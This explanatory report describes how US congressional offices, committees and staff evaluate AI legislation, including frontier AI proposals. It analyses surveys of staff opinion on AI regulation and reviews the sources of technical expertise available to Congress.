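# How US congressional staff evaluate AI regulation and frontier AI risk

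## How congressional offices handle an AI proposal

The United States Congress has 535 voting members: 100 senators and 435 representatives. In each two-year Congress they introduce thousands of bills, on subjects from farm subsidies to satellites, and no member can read more than a few of them. Each member hires staff to read bills, meet with the companies and advocates who want to pass or stop them, and recommend a position, but the member makes the decision.

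The same staff handle AI bills, many of which have little to do with catastrophe. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists bills on robocalls, deepfakes, sports betting, children's chatbots and chip exports. A smaller group of proposals concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their supporters fear large-scale harm from people misusing such models to build weapons or mount cyberattacks, or from loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

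No published study has followed congressional staff as they evaluate an AI bill. The evidence consists of official job descriptions, surveys, accounts by people who met staff, and news reporting. Job descriptions list what an office expects of an aide, which may differ from what the aide does on a busy day.

### What the proposals would do

Proposals on frontier AI come in a handful of forms, and one bill often combines several.

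- Transparency rules make developers publish or report information, such as their safety procedures, their test results and any serious incidents.
- Mandatory audits add an outside checker, who examines whether a developer's safety practices match its promises. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed the first state requirement for yearly independent audits of frontier models, according to Mintz's *AI* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin on Washington.
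- Licensing means that a developer needs the government's permission before it trains or releases a model. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 stops well short of that. Developers may give agencies early access to a model for up to 30 days before wider release, and the order expressly denies creating any mandatory license.
- Liability rules settle who pays when an AI system causes harm, and what an injured person has to prove.
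- Emergency shutdown powers, which the press calls kill switches, let the government order a company to turn off a dangerous system, or oblige the company to keep the means of doing so.
- A ban on superintelligence would forbid anyone to build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, wants one along with a pause on advanced AI, as reported in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).
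- Preemption is a federal law's overriding of state laws on the same subject. It protects nobody from AI by itself, but it often travels with rules that might. The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June 2026, pairs federal duties for developers with a three-year block on state laws about model development.

The AI bills that committees approve most easily don't bind anyone, unlike nearly everything on this list, so an aide can recommend them without making enemies. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee approved ten such bills, most of them unanimously, and Mintz noted that none imposes prescriptive regulatory requirements. Several direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to write voluntary guidelines or run voluntary programs, such as a national database of AI flaws.

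### Who works in a personal office

A personal office is the staff of one senator or representative, and it advises that member on every subject. The chief of staff manages the office and counsels the member on priorities and political consequences. The legislative director runs the policy work. In the Senate, according to the Senate Employment Office's *position descriptions*, the director reviews everything the legislative staff produce and oversees the recommendations on how to vote.

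Legislative assistants rank below the director, and each covers a set of policy subjects. One of them usually takes the first meeting on a bill. They also track bills, draft amendments, write memos and recommend whether the member should vote for a measure or cosponsor it (publicly sign on as a supporter). Legislative correspondents, often in their first or second job, answer constituents' mail, do research for senior staff and meet interest groups.

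Fellows are separate from this hierarchy. They are specialists whom an outside program places in an office for a limited time. One program, TechCongress (2026), recruits scientists and engineers, who report to a senior aide and do much of the same work as other staff. A fellow who is the only person in the office with a technical degree may have more influence on AI issues than the title suggests.

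A single congressional staffer may cover many issues. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* (2025) analyzed 1,377 job advertisements from personal offices. Advertisements for legislative assistants described portfolios of one to nine issues and commonly asked for no more than two years' experience in Congress. House legislative directors handled up to seven issues themselves while also supervising other staff. According to the study, members run their offices as they like, and one title can cover quite different jobs.

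The aide who handles AI probably handles several other issues too, and those issues seem to affect how the aide sees a proposal. In July 2023 the news site Axios profiled Republican aides working on AI legislation. Senator Todd Young had given the work to his legislative director and the legislative assistant who led on his Commerce Committee business, and a mathematician on a fellowship helped research options and draft text. Senator Mike Rounds relied on his national security adviser, and Representative Rob Wittman on an aide for military affairs. Young's aides would likely see an AI audit bill as a question about business regulation, while the aides to Rounds and Wittman might see it as a question about defense.

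### Committees and party leaders

A personal office can support a bill, but the bill usually needs a committee to advance it. Committee staff work either for the chair or for the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. They specialize in the committee's subjects and write most serious legislation in its field. Leadership staff work for the Speaker of the House, the Senate majority leader and the other party leaders, who largely control what reaches the floor. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, in its *Congressional staffer* profile, rates committee and leadership posts as the best for influencing legislation.

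When an aide to a House committee chair says that a bill has no future this year, that is close to a final decision because of the chair's powers. The chair sets the agenda, calls the hearings, selects the witnesses and picks the text that members will amend, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). Members amend that text and vote on sending it to the full chamber in a session called a markup. Senior committee staff exist to carry out the chair's goals, according to a later edition of the same guide, *House Committee Chairs* (Schneider and Koempel, 2018).

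A bill's subject determines which committee gets it. In the House, Energy and Commerce handles consumer protection and most business regulation, Science handles NIST and research, Judiciary handles liability and copyright, and Foreign Affairs handles chip exports. A broad AI bill can go to several committees at once, which gives several chairs the chance to stall it. A committee has no duty to act on a bill, and ProQuest's *Stage 3*, a guide to the legislative process, points out that deciding to do nothing kills a bill as surely as voting against it. A majority of House members can force a bill out of committee with a discharge petition, but these petitions rarely succeed.

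Members therefore do better with bills that go to their own committees. In an interview with the conservative outlet The Daily Signal, a guest named Brosnan said that successful bills more often than not come from members of the committee handling them. An author without a seat has to send staff to plead with that committee's staff. Three AI bills that passed at least one chamber in 2025 and 2026 fit the pattern rather well:

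| Bill | What it does | Progress | Sponsor's committee position |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Makes it a crime to publish sexual images without consent, including AI fakes | Became law, May 2025 | Senator Ted Cruz, chair of Senate Commerce |
| DEFIANCE Act | Lets victims of sexual deepfakes sue | Passed the Senate, January 2026 | Senator Richard Durbin, ranking member of Senate Judiciary |
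| KIDS Act | Combines several child-safety measures, including rules for chatbots | Passed the House, June 2026 | Representative Brett Guthrie, chair of House Energy and Commerce |

Three bills are a small sample, and none regulates frontier AI. They also address harms that hardly any politician will defend, which must have helped them at least as much as their sponsors' seats did.

### From an email to a recommendation

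Suppose an AI safety group (an advocacy organization mainly concerned with catastrophic harm from advanced AI) wants Congress to require audits of frontier models. Congressional offices do not publish their procedures, but staff job descriptions and accounts from people who have visited offices with such requests suggest a usual order of steps.

A group with an AI proposal emails the aides who cover technology. An interested aide offers a half-hour meeting, in the office or by video. The member is unlikely to attend, and so is the legislative director. Akash Wasil, who spoke to congressional offices about AI risk in 2023 while working with the Center for AI Safety, recalls in Akash and hath's *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* that he dealt mostly with legislative assistants and correspondents. Many asked whether he had draft legislation. Groups answer that request with model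 legislation, a complete bill text that an office can adopt or adapt. This saves the aide work and turns a general worry into specific text that a lawyer can check.

After the meeting, the aide has to work out whether the proposal is relevant to the member. This depends on whether the member has spoken about AI or made promises to voters about it, whether the member sits on a committee that would handle the bill, and whether another office is already leading on it. A senator on the Commerce Committee could question witnesses about audits and offer amendments at the markup, while a senator without a seat on any relevant committee can cosponsor the bill, give speeches and wait for it to reach the floor.

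Most proposals get no further than this, and the aide files the handout. If the answers are encouraging, the aide writes a memo, which typically explains what the bill would do, who supports and opposes it, how it fits the member's record, and what the aide recommends. The legislative director reads the memo and may send it back or stop it there. The chief of staff will also want a say if the bill is politically awkward. The member may get a page to read, or a few sentences between meetings.

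An aide's own opinion of AI is only one factor in what they recommend. An aide who privately thinks loss of control is likely may still advise against a bill because the member campaigned on cutting regulation. The reverse also happens, so a cosponsorship is poor evidence of what anyone on the staff believes.

The recommendation generally comes down to one of four choices.

- Ignore it. The office takes no position, and usually tells nobody.
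- Cosponsor it. This costs little work but leaves a public record that opponents can use.
- Amend it. The office asks the sponsor for changes as the price of support, or the member offers an amendment in committee.
- Lead on it. The member introduces the bill, which commits the staff to months of work: settling the text with Congress's drafting lawyers, finding a partner in the other party, answering companies' objections and courting the committee.

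Proposals also come from inside Congress. A member who has introduced a bill circulates a "Dear Colleague" letter asking others to cosponsor it, and the Senate Employment Office lists screening these letters among the legislative director's duties. It can be easier for an outside group to reach an office this way, because a request from another member comes with bill text and at least one politician willing to defend it.

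### Why most proposals stop early

Recalling one summer of meetings, Wasil estimated that about a tenth of the offices he met were thinking of introducing AI legislation or taking a central part in someone else's. The share across Congress was probably lower, because the offices that answered an email about AI were presumably the more interested ones. Public concern has grown a great deal since, so the share may be higher now, but nobody seems to have counted.

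Workload accounts for much of the attrition. A legislative assistant covers up to nine subjects and attends first to whatever has a deadline, such as a vote this week or a hearing tomorrow. A frontier AI bill with no hearing date has to wait. *When Interns Become Infrastructure*, an analysis of House spending records by the newsletter First Branch Forecast, reports that office budgets have been flat and that staffing levels began to fall again in 2025. Permanent entry-level jobs have gradually declined while offices take on more interns and other temporary staff. When these people leave after a few months, the office loses whatever they had learned about AI.

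When a member leads on a bill that goes to a committee they don't sit on, their office works on it for months, and the result depends on staff who answer to another member. A sensible legislative director will often prefer to spend those months on a subject where the member has a vote at the markup.

Staff act on their member's authority, so an aide has little reason to put a memo forward without a signal that the member cares about AI. Persuading an aide therefore seems easier than getting the office to act. Akash and hath describe aides who seemed worried about extinction and glad that someone was working on it, but who had no plan to act themselves and did not expect their member to.

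An office that ignores a proposal in March may cosponsor it in October, after a hearing or an accident, so silence is not always a rejection. But when a Congress ends, every bill that has not become law lapses. Sponsors then have to reintroduce their bills, and each office has to decide again whether to sign on.

### Federal AI legislation from 2023 to 2026

Congress has talked about AI far more than it has legislated on it. The main dates are these:

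- June to December 2023: Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, presented a framework for AI legislation and held nine closed forums with executives, researchers and advocates. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime for advanced models. Neither effort produced a law.
- May 2024: Schumer's bipartisan Senate group published a roadmap that left the drafting to committees.
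- December 2024: The House's bipartisan AI task force, twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats, published its report, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations.
- May 19, 2025: Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act.
- July 1, 2025: The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- June 2026: Trump signed the order on voluntary pre-release access. Two days later, on June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a draft for comment. The Science Committee's ten bills followed on June 25.
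- July 23, 2026: House members introduced a separate bill on audits and transparency reports, which they drew from that draft, as reported by Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.
- September 2026: Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led a call for House leaders to act at once, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). By the end of the month the only AI measure with a plausible chance before the elections concerned electricity costs, and News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) called it relatively toothless.
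- November 2026: Democrats won control of both chambers.

The task force report is the nearest thing the House has to an agreed position. Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired the group with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as co-chair. They recommended moving in steps and relying on existing agencies to regulate AI in their own fields, such as health care and finance. The topics of the report's fifteen chapters include privacy, national security, copyright, energy and preemption, but no chapter is devoted to loss of control or catastrophic risk. An aide looking there in 2025 for a bipartisan position on frontier AI would have found caution about regulating too early and little about the dangers that AI safety groups describe.

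In August 2026, Steptoe's tracker listed only one enacted measure, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The tracker is selective, and the annual defense authorization, a must-pass bill to which members attach other measures, also contains provisions on military AI. Congress has not passed a general law requiring frontier developers to disclose their safety practices, submit to audits or obtain a license, and it has not overridden the states' AI laws.

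### The incoming Congress and the AI safety caucus

Democrats will take the committee chairs when the 120th Congress convenes with a new majority in January 2027. Trahan's deputy chief of staff told Reuters that Trahan plans bills on independent testing of leading models and on companies' liability (*Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress*, Claims Journal, 2026). Zoe Lofgren of California is seeking the chair of the House Science Committee. Newsweek reported that Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan wants a joint House-Senate committee on AI safety, modeled on the one that oversaw atomic energy after 1946.

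An AI law would be hard to pass because Trump has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules for AI, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could try to put AI rules into must-pass bills, and that the odds of legislation are higher than people think. Even without a law, committee chairs can hold hearings and compel company executives to testify, which will give committee staff a good deal of AI work.

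Personal offices have a new source of help in the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a voluntary group of members. George Whitesides (D-CA), Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) and Beyer (D-VA) launched it on November 19, 2026. The caucus promises to endorse bipartisan bills, connect offices with outside specialists, and bring in developers, experts and officials to brief members and staff after serious AI incidents, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026). It also offers members without a relevant committee seat a way to contribute to legislation.

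Those plans address the reasons proposals stall. Overworked aides get briefings, and when a member joins the caucus, the staff learn that AI is worth their time. The caucus has three co-chairs and 26 founding members, including Obernolte, Lieu, Lofgren and Trahan. Seven of the 26 are Republicans. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considered this notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. The caucus has no record to judge yet, and its members still need the committees because it cannot hold a markup or send a bill to the floor.

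## What surveys of staff show about AI

Two organizations regularly survey congressional aides anonymously, which gives more direct evidence of what aides believe than cosponsorships do. The congressional news outlet Punchbowl News runs the Canvass with the public affairs firm LSG, and CNCT, a networking app for congressional staff, runs Capitol Pulse. Neither seems to have asked staff how likely they think a catastrophe from frontier AI is, or whether they would support audits or licensing. Most of the published questions on AI are about legislation in general, such as whether it will pass and which level of government should write it.

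Survey questions for congressional staff may cover the aide's own opinion, the opinion of the member the aide works for, or what Congress will do. An aide might want strict rules, work for a senator who opposes them, and expect no law to pass. News coverage tends not to distinguish between these. For example, the headline of Punchbowl News' *Lawmakers want Congress to lead on AI regulation* refers to lawmakers, but their senior aides answered the survey.

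### Who takes the Canvass

LSG surveys chiefs of staff, legislative directors, communications directors, press secretaries and committee staff directors, usually five times a year. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025), 37% of the 85 respondents were chiefs of staff, 23% were communications directors, and only 13% were legislative directors or their deputies. About half had worked in Congress for ten years or more.

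LSG's list of job titles does not include legislative assistants, so The Canvass covers the staff who write memos less well than the staff who can block them.

Respondents also choose to take part, and Punchbowl News (2023) ended an article about one edition by inviting readers to join. The published results give no response rate, but it is probably low, since two other surveys of congressional staff had rates of about 5%. The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, invited more than 2,700 senior staffers to a survey in 2023, and its *State of the Congress 2024* (2024) reports that 138 completed it. In 2017, academic researchers sent LegBranch's *Congressional Capacity Survey* to 8,485 people, and 441 replied.

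A low response rate does little to bias a survey's results if the people who reply resemble those who don't, but nobody outside LSG can check whether they do in the Canvass.

### What members want, according to their aides

In September 2023, LSG asked congressional aides how important it was "to the member of Congress you work for" that Congress prioritize legislation to reduce the potential risks of AI development. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* reports that 63% said it was important, 14% said it was unimportant, and 23% were neutral or did not know. Democratic aides were more likely than Republican aides to say it was important (71% compared with 55%).

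This is the most encouraging number for supporters of regulation in any Canvass, but it's easy to read too much into it. LSG asked the question in the same month that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed their licensing regime, when Congress was paying unusual attention to AI. Staff could have taken "potential risks" to mean deepfakes and job losses as easily as bioweapons. They could also call the issue important without committing their office to anything, and they did not have to rank AI against the budget or the border.

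The answers are also secondhand. A chief of staff probably knows the member's views better than most people do, but political scientists have found that senior aides misjudge what constituents want, so their reports of other people's opinions deserve some caution.

### Whether staff expect a law

The same aides had little hope of legislation. Only 13% thought Congress was likely to pass AI regulation that year, compared with 82% for a bill renewing the Federal Aviation Administration's authority. Later editions brought similar pessimism:

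| Survey | Respondents | Statement | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Not stated | AI regulation is likely to pass this year | 13% | 16% | 11% |
| February 2024 | 118 | AI regulation is likely to pass in 2024 | 14% | 15% | 12% |
| November 2025 | 85 | Preemption of state AI rules is likely to pass in 2026 | 25% | 11% | 38% |
| April 2026 | Not stated | A federal AI framework is likely to pass in this Congress | 11% | 5% | 18% |

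The February 2024 figures come from Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill February 2024 Edition* (2024), in which 43% of respondents called AI regulation "very unlikely". The latest figures come from its *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). No later Canvass result on AI seems to have been published, so there is no data yet on what staff expect after the November 2026 elections.

LSG changed the subject of the question each time the number in the third-to-last column moved much, so the rise in 2025 and sharp fall by the following spring may not show a trend. A federal framework might contain preemption along with duties for developers, and aides could reasonably think that the whole package was less likely to pass than preemption alone. LSG also dropped the option "neither likely nor unlikely", which 12% of respondents chose in February 2024. In November 2025, respondents had to pick a side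 or say they didn't know.

Punchbowl News' *The Canvass 2023* (2023), a year-end review, combines surveys of two different groups when it reports the share who thought AI regulation was likely to pass: 21% in July, 13% in October and 8% in November. LSG surveyed lobbyists and other Washington professionals for the first two figures and congressional staff for the third, so the three figures don't show a trend within Congress. Among staff, the share was 13% in September and 8% in November, when the year was nearly over.

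Republican aides were over three times as likely as Democratic aides to expect preemption, 38% against 11%. They may have had better information, since Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House and their leaders were pushing the idea. They may also have been hopeful. In that edition, LSG asked about ten subjects, from cryptocurrency to the farm bill, and Republican aides were more optimistic than Democratic aides about every one, by an average of 19 points. Most of the 27-point gap on preemption could therefore be the majority party's general confidence that it would get things done.

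Even among the Republican aides, 60% said preemption was unlikely to pass, and only 9% said it was very likely to. They must have remembered the Senate's lopsided vote against a moratorium that July.

### How good the forecasts are

The doubters have been right about AI so far, since none of the measures in the table has become law. This is weak evidence for their view, though, because most bills fail.

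On harder questions, the respondents have made some large mistakes. In the September 2023 survey, the one with the 13% forecast for AI, 92% expected a government shutdown before January 2024, but none occurred. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill June 2023 Edition* (2023), 55% predicted that Kevin McCarthy would remain Speaker for the entire Congress, but the House removed him that October. In November 2025, 90% expected Republicans to hold the Senate in the 2026 elections, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass 2025* (2025), but Democrats won.

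Senior aides presumably know more than the public about which legislation is advancing this month, but their guesses about the next year seem to follow the conventional wisdom in Washington, which can change quickly.

The forecasts still matter because staff act on them. A legislative director who thinks a federal AI framework has a one-in-ten chance of passing has good reason not to spend months on it, whatever the member thinks of AI. If enough offices reason this way, the framework becomes less likely to pass. In April 2026, 43% of respondents expected online protections for children to pass, about four times the share who expected an AI framework to pass. An office that wanted to act on AI that spring would have had better prospects starting with child safety.

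### How much 85 answers can show

Small samples produce noisy percentages. If LSG had drawn its 85 respondents at random, the usual formula for a 95% margin of error would apply:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer and n is the number of respondents. The margin is widest when p is one half, and with n = 85 it is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 85), or about 11 percentage points. For the 25% who expected preemption, the margin is about 9 points, so the true share among all senior staff could plausibly be from 16% to 34%.

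A comparison between the parties is shakier, because each party's figure rests on about half the sample and both carry errors. The 2025 survey had 41 Democratic and 44 Republican respondents. The margin on the difference between them is

1.96 × √(0.11 × 0.89 / 41 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 44) ≈ 0.17

or 17 points. The gap of 27 points is larger than that, so chance alone probably didn't produce it, but the real gap could be as small as 10 points or as large as 44.

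The September 2023 result on members' priorities is less secure because the slides don't include the number of respondents. The June 2023 edition had 146 and the February 2024 edition had 118. If the September sample was between those sizes, the margin of error on the difference between the parties was 15 to 17 points, about as large as the reported difference of 16. It is plausible that Democratic members cared more about AI risk than Republican members did, but this survey alone isn't enough to establish it.

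All of these margins understate the uncertainty because they assume a random sample. They cover chance variation in who was sampled, but not any difference between aides who answer surveys and those who don't. LSG also seems to have weighted the 2025 answers, since no whole number of the 41 Democrats gives the reported 11% (four would round to 10% and five to 12%). Weighting usually widens the margin a little. The published results include no explanation of the weighting.

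### What aides want themselves

Capitol Pulse comes closer to the aides' own opinions. Its respondents are users of CNCT, a social app that David Tennent, a former digital director for a Republican congressman, created to help staff find one another for coffee and events after the pandemic. Roll Call's *Networking hasn’t bounced back from COVID-19* (2022) reported that only people with House or Senate email addresses could join at the start. The respondents are therefore very likely real staff, but they chose to join a social app, and many may not work on legislation.

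The AI results are available to the public mainly through articles on HillFaith, a Christian website for congressional aides. The articles omit the sample sizes, and CNCT does not appear to have published them either, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error.

A widely repeated result comes from HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs*, which reported that 57% of respondents favored a reasonable combination of federal and state regulation, and 37% wanted federal regulation only. State regulation only and regulation by executive order drew 3% each. Support for the combination was nearly the same among Republican aides (57.5%) and Democratic aides (57%), so the share of respondents from each party would barely affect the overall figure.

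The 57% result shows that many respondents disliked an exclusively federal system, but not how they would advise a member to vote on the preemption clause of the Great American AI Act. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) goes too far in taking it as support for a "decentralized approach". Few people will choose against a combination described as "reasonable", and aides could mean very different things by such a combination. One might want states free to regulate whatever they like. Another might want Congress to take over the rules for frontier developers and leave child safety and consumer fraud to the states, which is close to what some supporters of preemption propose.

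The other prominent result is weaker. HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI* reports that 86% of all responding staffers prefer the federal government to private industry as the regulator of AI. The article explains that this figure is the average of 77% for Republican aides and 96% for Democratic aides. That average equals the share of all respondents only if the two parties were equally represented, and they apparently weren't, based on the article's other numbers.

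Among aides over 30, 88% chose the government, as did 94% of younger aides. If every respondent belonged to one of these age groups, the overall share must be between 88% and 94%, so it cannot be 86%. The split by chamber, 93% in the Senate and 84% in the House, narrows the range to between 88% and 93%. Since 77% of Republicans and 96% of Democrats chose the government, an overall share in that range would require Democrats to make up at least 58% of respondents.

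Averaging the parties may have been a rough but reasonable attempt to correct for the sample's partisan imbalance, since Congress is closely divided. But the result is an estimate for a hypothetical balanced sample, and HillFaith presents it as a count of the people who answered.

There may be simpler explanations, such as respondents who skipped the age question or mistakes in the article. Another Capitol Pulse result makes mistakes seem more likely. HillFaith's *Most Congressional Staffers Are Thumbs Down on Facebook AI* reports that 71% of Democratic aides and 61% of Republican aides disapproved of Meta employees using AI to create Facebook content. By age, it reports disapproval from 62% of those under 30 and 45% of those over 30. Both sets of figures can be right only if nearly all the respondents were Republicans under 30, which is hard to believe because the poll also reports results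 for Democrats and older staff.

Even if the 86% figure is accurate, it is little evidence of what aides think about frontier AI, because an aide who prefers the government to private industry as a regulator may still think that existing law is enough. The share preferring private industry was 23% among Republican aides, 4% among Democratic aides, and 15% among aides in policy jobs, who are the most likely to read an AI bill.

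HillFaith's *Dem Aides Lead Opposition to Govt. AI Equity Stakes* reports that 63% of respondents to a separate Capitol Pulse question opposed government ownership stakes in AI companies. Opposition was higher among Democratic aides (72%) than Republican aides (54%). This is the reverse of what a general Democratic preference for a larger government role would suggest, which shows that general attitudes can be a poor guide to views on a specific proposal. Democratic aides may have been considering which president would manage the shares.

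CNCT has also asked aides about their own use of AI, and HillFaith's *Hill GOPers More Likely than Dems to Use AI at Work* reports that 56% used it regularly or sometimes. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) describes a larger Penta Group survey, which found that AI now informs the views of 27% of federal policymakers and senior staff. An aide who uses a chatbot to summarize a bill could hold any opinion on how to regulate the company that made it.

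### A better survey of different officials

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) used a sounder method than the surveys of Congress, but it covered elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that specializes in such surveys, drew random samples of officials serving places with more than 1,000 residents. It collected 524 complete responses in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in 2023, after it. The researchers filed their analysis plan in advance and published the questions, sample makeup and weighting method.

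The share agreeing that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. The margin of error on this change is about 6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 18-point rise. Support rose 9 points among Democrats, from 75% to 84%, and 25 points among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

Support varied widely by policy. Across both waves, 72% backed regulation to ensure that deployed AI systems are safe, robust and fair, and 80% backed stricter data privacy rules, while 58% opposed a universal basic income. Democrats and Republicans had fairly similar expectations of how AI would affect the country but differed much more over what the government should do about it. If the same is true of congressional staff, a Republican aide could be convinced that the danger is real and still not support a bill to address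 it.

The officials' view of AI's long-run effects also became more negative. In 2022, 37% expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. A year later the figures were 22% and 55%. Of the published results, this one relates most closely to the concerns of AI safety groups, but the link is weak because a negative effect could mean unemployment or surveillance as well as loss of control. The researchers also built an experiment into this question, which makes it a less straightforward measure of opinion than the others.

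Hatz and colleagues warn, with good reason, that their results may not carry over to federal policymakers. Most of the local officials they surveyed did not expect their government to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and just over half felt too poorly informed to make them. They could agree that someone should regulate AI without having to choose a bill, offend a donor or respond to a company's lawyers. They were also elected politicians giving their own views, whereas congressional aides work for an elected politician. Most were over 60, while most Canvass respondents are between 25 and 40. The officials were selected at random, but those who replied may differ from those who did not.

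The survey also dates from September 2023. That year the parties seemed to be converging on AI regulation, at least in local government, but in Congress they appear to have diverged since. A reporter for the news site NOTUS built a database of members' public statements and bills on AI. The resulting article, *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, concludes that members' views now largely follow party, with Democrats mostly wanting more guardrails and Republicans mostly preferring a hands-off approach. Members' private opinions may differ, but their public statements are what an aide has to work with. The 55% of Republican aides who described AI-risk legislation as important to their member might answer differently today, and LSG does not seem to have published a repeat of the question.

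## Where staff learn about AI

A legislative assistant who has to advise on an AI bill often starts with little guidance. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond, who runs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning think tank, describes a typical request for help from an aide whose boss wants to do something on AI but has given no other direction.

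Staff wanted better advice long before ChatGPT. In a 2016 Congressional Management Foundation survey, 81% of senior aides called access to high-quality nonpartisan expertise "very important", but only 24% were "very satisfied" with what they had, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The question covered policy in general, and some of the other 76% may have been fairly satisfied, so the result doesn't show how badly informed staff were about technology.

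Companies and advocacy groups are eager to brief an aide on AI. The other main sources are below, with rough estimates of speed.

| Source | Who pays | How fast it answers | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service | Congress | By the aide's deadline, in less depth if time is short | A recommendation |
| Government Accountability Office's technology team | Congress | Often a year or so for a full assessment | The newest models |
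| Think tanks | Foundations, companies, individual donors | A day for a call, months for a report | The best case against their own position |
| News and newsletters | Subscribers and advertisers | The same day | Bills and risks that made no news that week |
| Fellows | Mostly foundations, sometimes companies | At once, from the next desk | Subjects outside the fellow's field |
| Training courses | Universities, foundations, trade groups | On fixed dates | Advice on a particular bill |
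| AI chatbots | Congress or the office | In seconds | A reliable warning when the answer is wrong |

### The agencies that work for Congress

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, answers questions from members and their staff. Its director, Karen Donfried, told the Committee on House Administration in June 2026 that its work is nonpartisan and confidential: "No one is ever going to know what any of you asked CRS." An aide whose boss campaigned against regulation can therefore ask how licensing AI models would work without the question becoming public.

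Donfried also promised to meet deadlines, and acknowledged that this can conflict with depth. If an aide asks for a fully cited memo on too short a deadline, a CRS analyst may call to ask what the member most urgently needs to know, then answer only that question.

Congressional Research Service (CRS) analysts explain the options and the arguments for each, but they don't tell an office which to choose. This works well for questions about existing law, but less well for loss of control over AI, where well-known scientists disagree about the danger and an aide has to decide whom to believe.

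The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in 2019. Transformer reports that the team has grown from 49 people to more than 100. It writes long assessments of new technologies and helps committees oversee federal science programs. AI developers can release several generations of models while GAO prepares one assessment, so GAO's reports are better for explaining lasting problems, such as how to test a system, than for describing what the latest models can do.

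The Brennan Center proposes that the GAO team also run a hub that collects research and introduces offices to outside experts. The hub might help a busy aide more than another long report, since a half-hour call with the right professor can settle a technical point before a markup.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on technology, and closed it in 1995. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) dates OTA's founding to 1974, when the office began work.

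The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced about 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of polygraph tests. Committee leaders requested them, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. OTA answered some requests quickly and others with studies that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The committee that asked got the full report, and every member could get a summary. Republicans under Speaker Newt Gingrich abolished the office as part of a push for smaller government.

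People on both the left and the right want OTA back. Moran, writing for a partner of the liberal magazine The American Prospect, argues that OTA gave lawmakers a source of information about new technology other than the industry selling it. In 2018, Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, and Zach Graves, a colleague of Hammond's at FAI, argued for reviving it. Kosar told Transformer that legislators need a broker to help them understand what lobbyists leave out.

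The first argument against reviving OTA is that Congress could expand GAO and CRS without creating another bureaucracy. The GAO team took on OTA's old mission, and CRS answers urgent questions. Kosar considers the GAO team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. Germany's experience suggests that detailed studies need not be too slow for AI, which is another possible objection. Its parliament kept an office equivalent to OTA and had a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT's launch.

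A more serious difficulty is that committees are less central to Congress than they were in the 1990s. Graves, who supports a new OTA, thinks it would have to adapt to this change. Legislative assistants in personal offices could not request reports from the old OTA or count on seeing the full text. A new office would have to take questions from these aides, or most of the people who hold first meetings on AI bills would get little from it.

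Money is a smaller obstacle than it looks. OTA cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's dollars. Graves estimates that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million, which Kosar would call a rounding error in federal spending. But voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians want to campaign for more.

### Fellows and what they do

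Without a technology office of its own, Congress borrows experts. Four programs supply or train many of the people who work on AI:

- The Horizon Institute for Public Service places specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A job posting at Rutgers University offers one or two years of funding and a salary of $78,000 to more than $190,000, depending on experience.
- TechCongress places technologists with members and committees. According to TechCongress' *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows*, one data scientist who had worked at Google joined the minority staff of the Senate's homeland security committee to work on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.
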